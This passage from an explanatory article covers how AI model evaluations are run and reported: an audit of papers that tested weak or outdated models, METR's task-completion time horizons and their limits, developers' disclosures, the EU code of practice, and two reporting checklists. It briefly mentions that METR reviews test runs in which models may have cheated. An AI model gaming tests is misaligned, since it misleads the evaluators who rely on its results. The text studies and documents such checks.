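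The median gap of 10.45 points doesn't include the effect of settings. Epoch uses a model's best score on each benchmark under any settings, so a paper that tested GPT-5 with reasoning switched off gets the same ECI score as one that tested it with its best settings. The gap between a paper's results and what the best systems could do may therefore be larger than the index shows.

Small losses from several settings can combine into a large one. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ remains. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine changes would reduce a score on a set of programming tasks from 80.8% to 9.9%. But only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements, and each of those also involves a change of model. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are much better evidence of a harness's effect, because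 the model stayed the same.

### Conclusions about "AI" in general

Every paper in the audit tested at least one specific model, but an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. In an example invented by Gringras and Salahshoor, researchers test GPT-4o mini on medical diagnosis without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads either one cannot tell that the result came from a small, cheap model with its most useful features switched off.

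The 52.5% is an estimate because DeepSeek missed about a quarter of the general conclusions that people had identified. The researchers corrected its count using 231 papers they had labelled by hand. The two researchers sometimes disagreed, and the estimate is 50.2% with one person's labels and 58.6% with the other's. In the hand-labelled papers, the share with general conclusions rose from 42.4% for 2022–2024 to 59.9% for 2025–2026.

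The audit counts general statements about current AI in the same way, regardless of how well a paper's tests support them. A paper has some grounds for such a statement if it tested ten of the best models from different companies, but almost none if it tested only one cheap model.

It also found that papers with disappointing results had not used older models than papers with good ones. The difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, which is well within chance.

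In fields where readers would expect a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers had all the problems at once, meaning that they tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, had a problem with settings, and drew a general conclusion without a human comparison. The figure is 36.8% under a looser definition, in which either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough to meet the last condition.

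None of this shows that the papers' findings are wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. They didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they can't say how many results would change with a newer model or better settings. A 2024 paper that found a model unreliable at some legal task may still be right about 2026 models, but somebody would have to rerun the test to find out.

### METR's time horizon

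Specialist evaluators test new models soon after release, and sometimes before it, but need a result that people can understand without knowing the benchmark. METR uses the time horizon for this purpose. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

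METR pays skilled professionals to do many of its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 2 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

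A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

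The human times come from people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer on their first day. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day of that employee's work.

METR seems to put more effort into elicitation than most of the papers in the audit. It first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. After these runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens, and people review runs in which the model may have cheated. The horizon is therefore the best result with a stated amount of effort, and a different harness could change it.

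### Running out of tasks

As models improve, they succeed on nearly all of METR's tasks, and too few tasks are hard enough to show where success falls to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

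Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the others.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every set of assumptions it tested. But if the human completion times were off by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves people who failed a task out of its averages, and including them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

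However, a doubling of a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 models to compare how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for AI. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

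In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

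The new tests also include work without a simple right answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers would have to agree on what counts as success before they could express results like these as a time horizon.

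Critics argue that METR horizons are misleading about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. Naam estimates that, at 80% reliability, the METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam calculated these horizons from ECI scores instead of taking them from METR's tests, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Some difference is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and unwritten rules. METR also reports that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. A time horizon is a reasonable way to compare models on well-defined technical tasks, but a poor guide to how long a job a manager can hand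 over.

### What developers disclose

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but their announcements can be hard to interpret. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but disclosed only in a footnote that the score came from changed settings. That is more than most papers in the audit disclose, but a reader who skipped the footnote would have compared results from different harnesses without knowing it.

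Outside evaluators can't always publish the evidence for their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could say where the removals affected its conclusions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check it.

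The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a standard for the tests themselves. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, tests of the most capable models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risks, should use elicitation that is at least state of the art. To reduce the risk of underestimating a model, testers should adjust the computing budget, harness, tools and prompts, and fine-tune the model where appropriate. Their elicitation should at least match what realistic misusers could achieve, and the test should resemble the way people will use the model.

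These conditions are close to the ones Clymer sets for treating a red team's failure as evidence of safety. But under the code, developers send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full. Better elicitation under the code may therefore be of little help to a buyer or researcher who has only the public announcement.

### Two checklists

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for published tests. Jo and Wilson argue that a score needs a theory of what it measures, and they propose a four-item Evaluation Card that overlaps with the checklist less than one might expect.

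| Subject | VERSIO-AI | Evaluation Card |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, test dates, and why the testers chose this version | Not included |
| Type of claim | Whether it concerns the best models, models in ordinary use, or one class of model | What a higher score means |
| Comparison | What the testers compared the model with | Not included |
| Settings | Reasoning, effort, tools, harness, prompts, sampling and number of runs | Which factors the testers varied and which they held fixed |
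| Structure of the tasks | Not included | Whether the tasks involve separate skills |
| Robustness | Not included | Whether the result holds under another theory of the ability |
| Conclusion | Whether it matches the evidence | Not included |

A paper that reports all 13 VERSIO-AI items would let another researcher reconstruct most of the test, but it could still leave readers unsure what the score measures. The Evaluation Card does cover what the score means, but it doesn't explicitly require the model's name.

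Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit the exact model version, the type of claim or, where it applies, whether reasoning was on. A separate specification for the checklist lists the version and the test date as the grounds for rejection instead, and they acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two. All four details take little effort to report, so a journal could require them all. The test date seems especially important, since its absence is the main reason the audit's own estimate is so uncertain.

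The following statement would meet both standards. It describes an invented test in which a postal company tries an invented model, Norvo 3 Pro, with `morv`, the company's private tool for calculating postage.

> From 16 to 18 November 2026, the company tested Norvo 3 Pro (version `norvo-3-pro-2026-11-02`) through its developer's paid programming interface. It chose this model because it was the developer's strongest and the one the company's own staff would use. The results apply only to this model in this setup. Reasoning was on, at high effort, and the model had `morv` but no web search or way to run code. Its input was a page of documentation and a plain request for the price, with no demonstrations. The harness kept all earlier messages and allowed 20 calls per request. The model attempted 100 requests five times each, at the default temperature, and gave exactly the right price in 94%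 of attempts (95% confidence interval 91% to 97%, allowing for the repeated requests). Ten postal clerks with the same documentation scored 97%. The model was right in 317 of 320 attempts (99%) on 64 ordinary letters, but in only 153 of 180 (85%) on 36 heavy parcels, which need an extra argument. The overall score hides this weakness. Three rewordings of the requests gave overall scores of 92% to 95%. The company didn't vary the harness or the temperature. With this documentation and harness, Norvo 3 Pro can price letters reliably, but a person should check its prices for heavy parcels.

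An abstract doesn't have room for all of this, but it could say that in November 2026 Norvo 3 Pro, with reasoning on and a page of documentation, used a private postage tool to price 99% of letters and 85% of heavy parcels correctly. That sentence names the model, the main settings and the date, and readers can see that the company didn't test the model without documentation.
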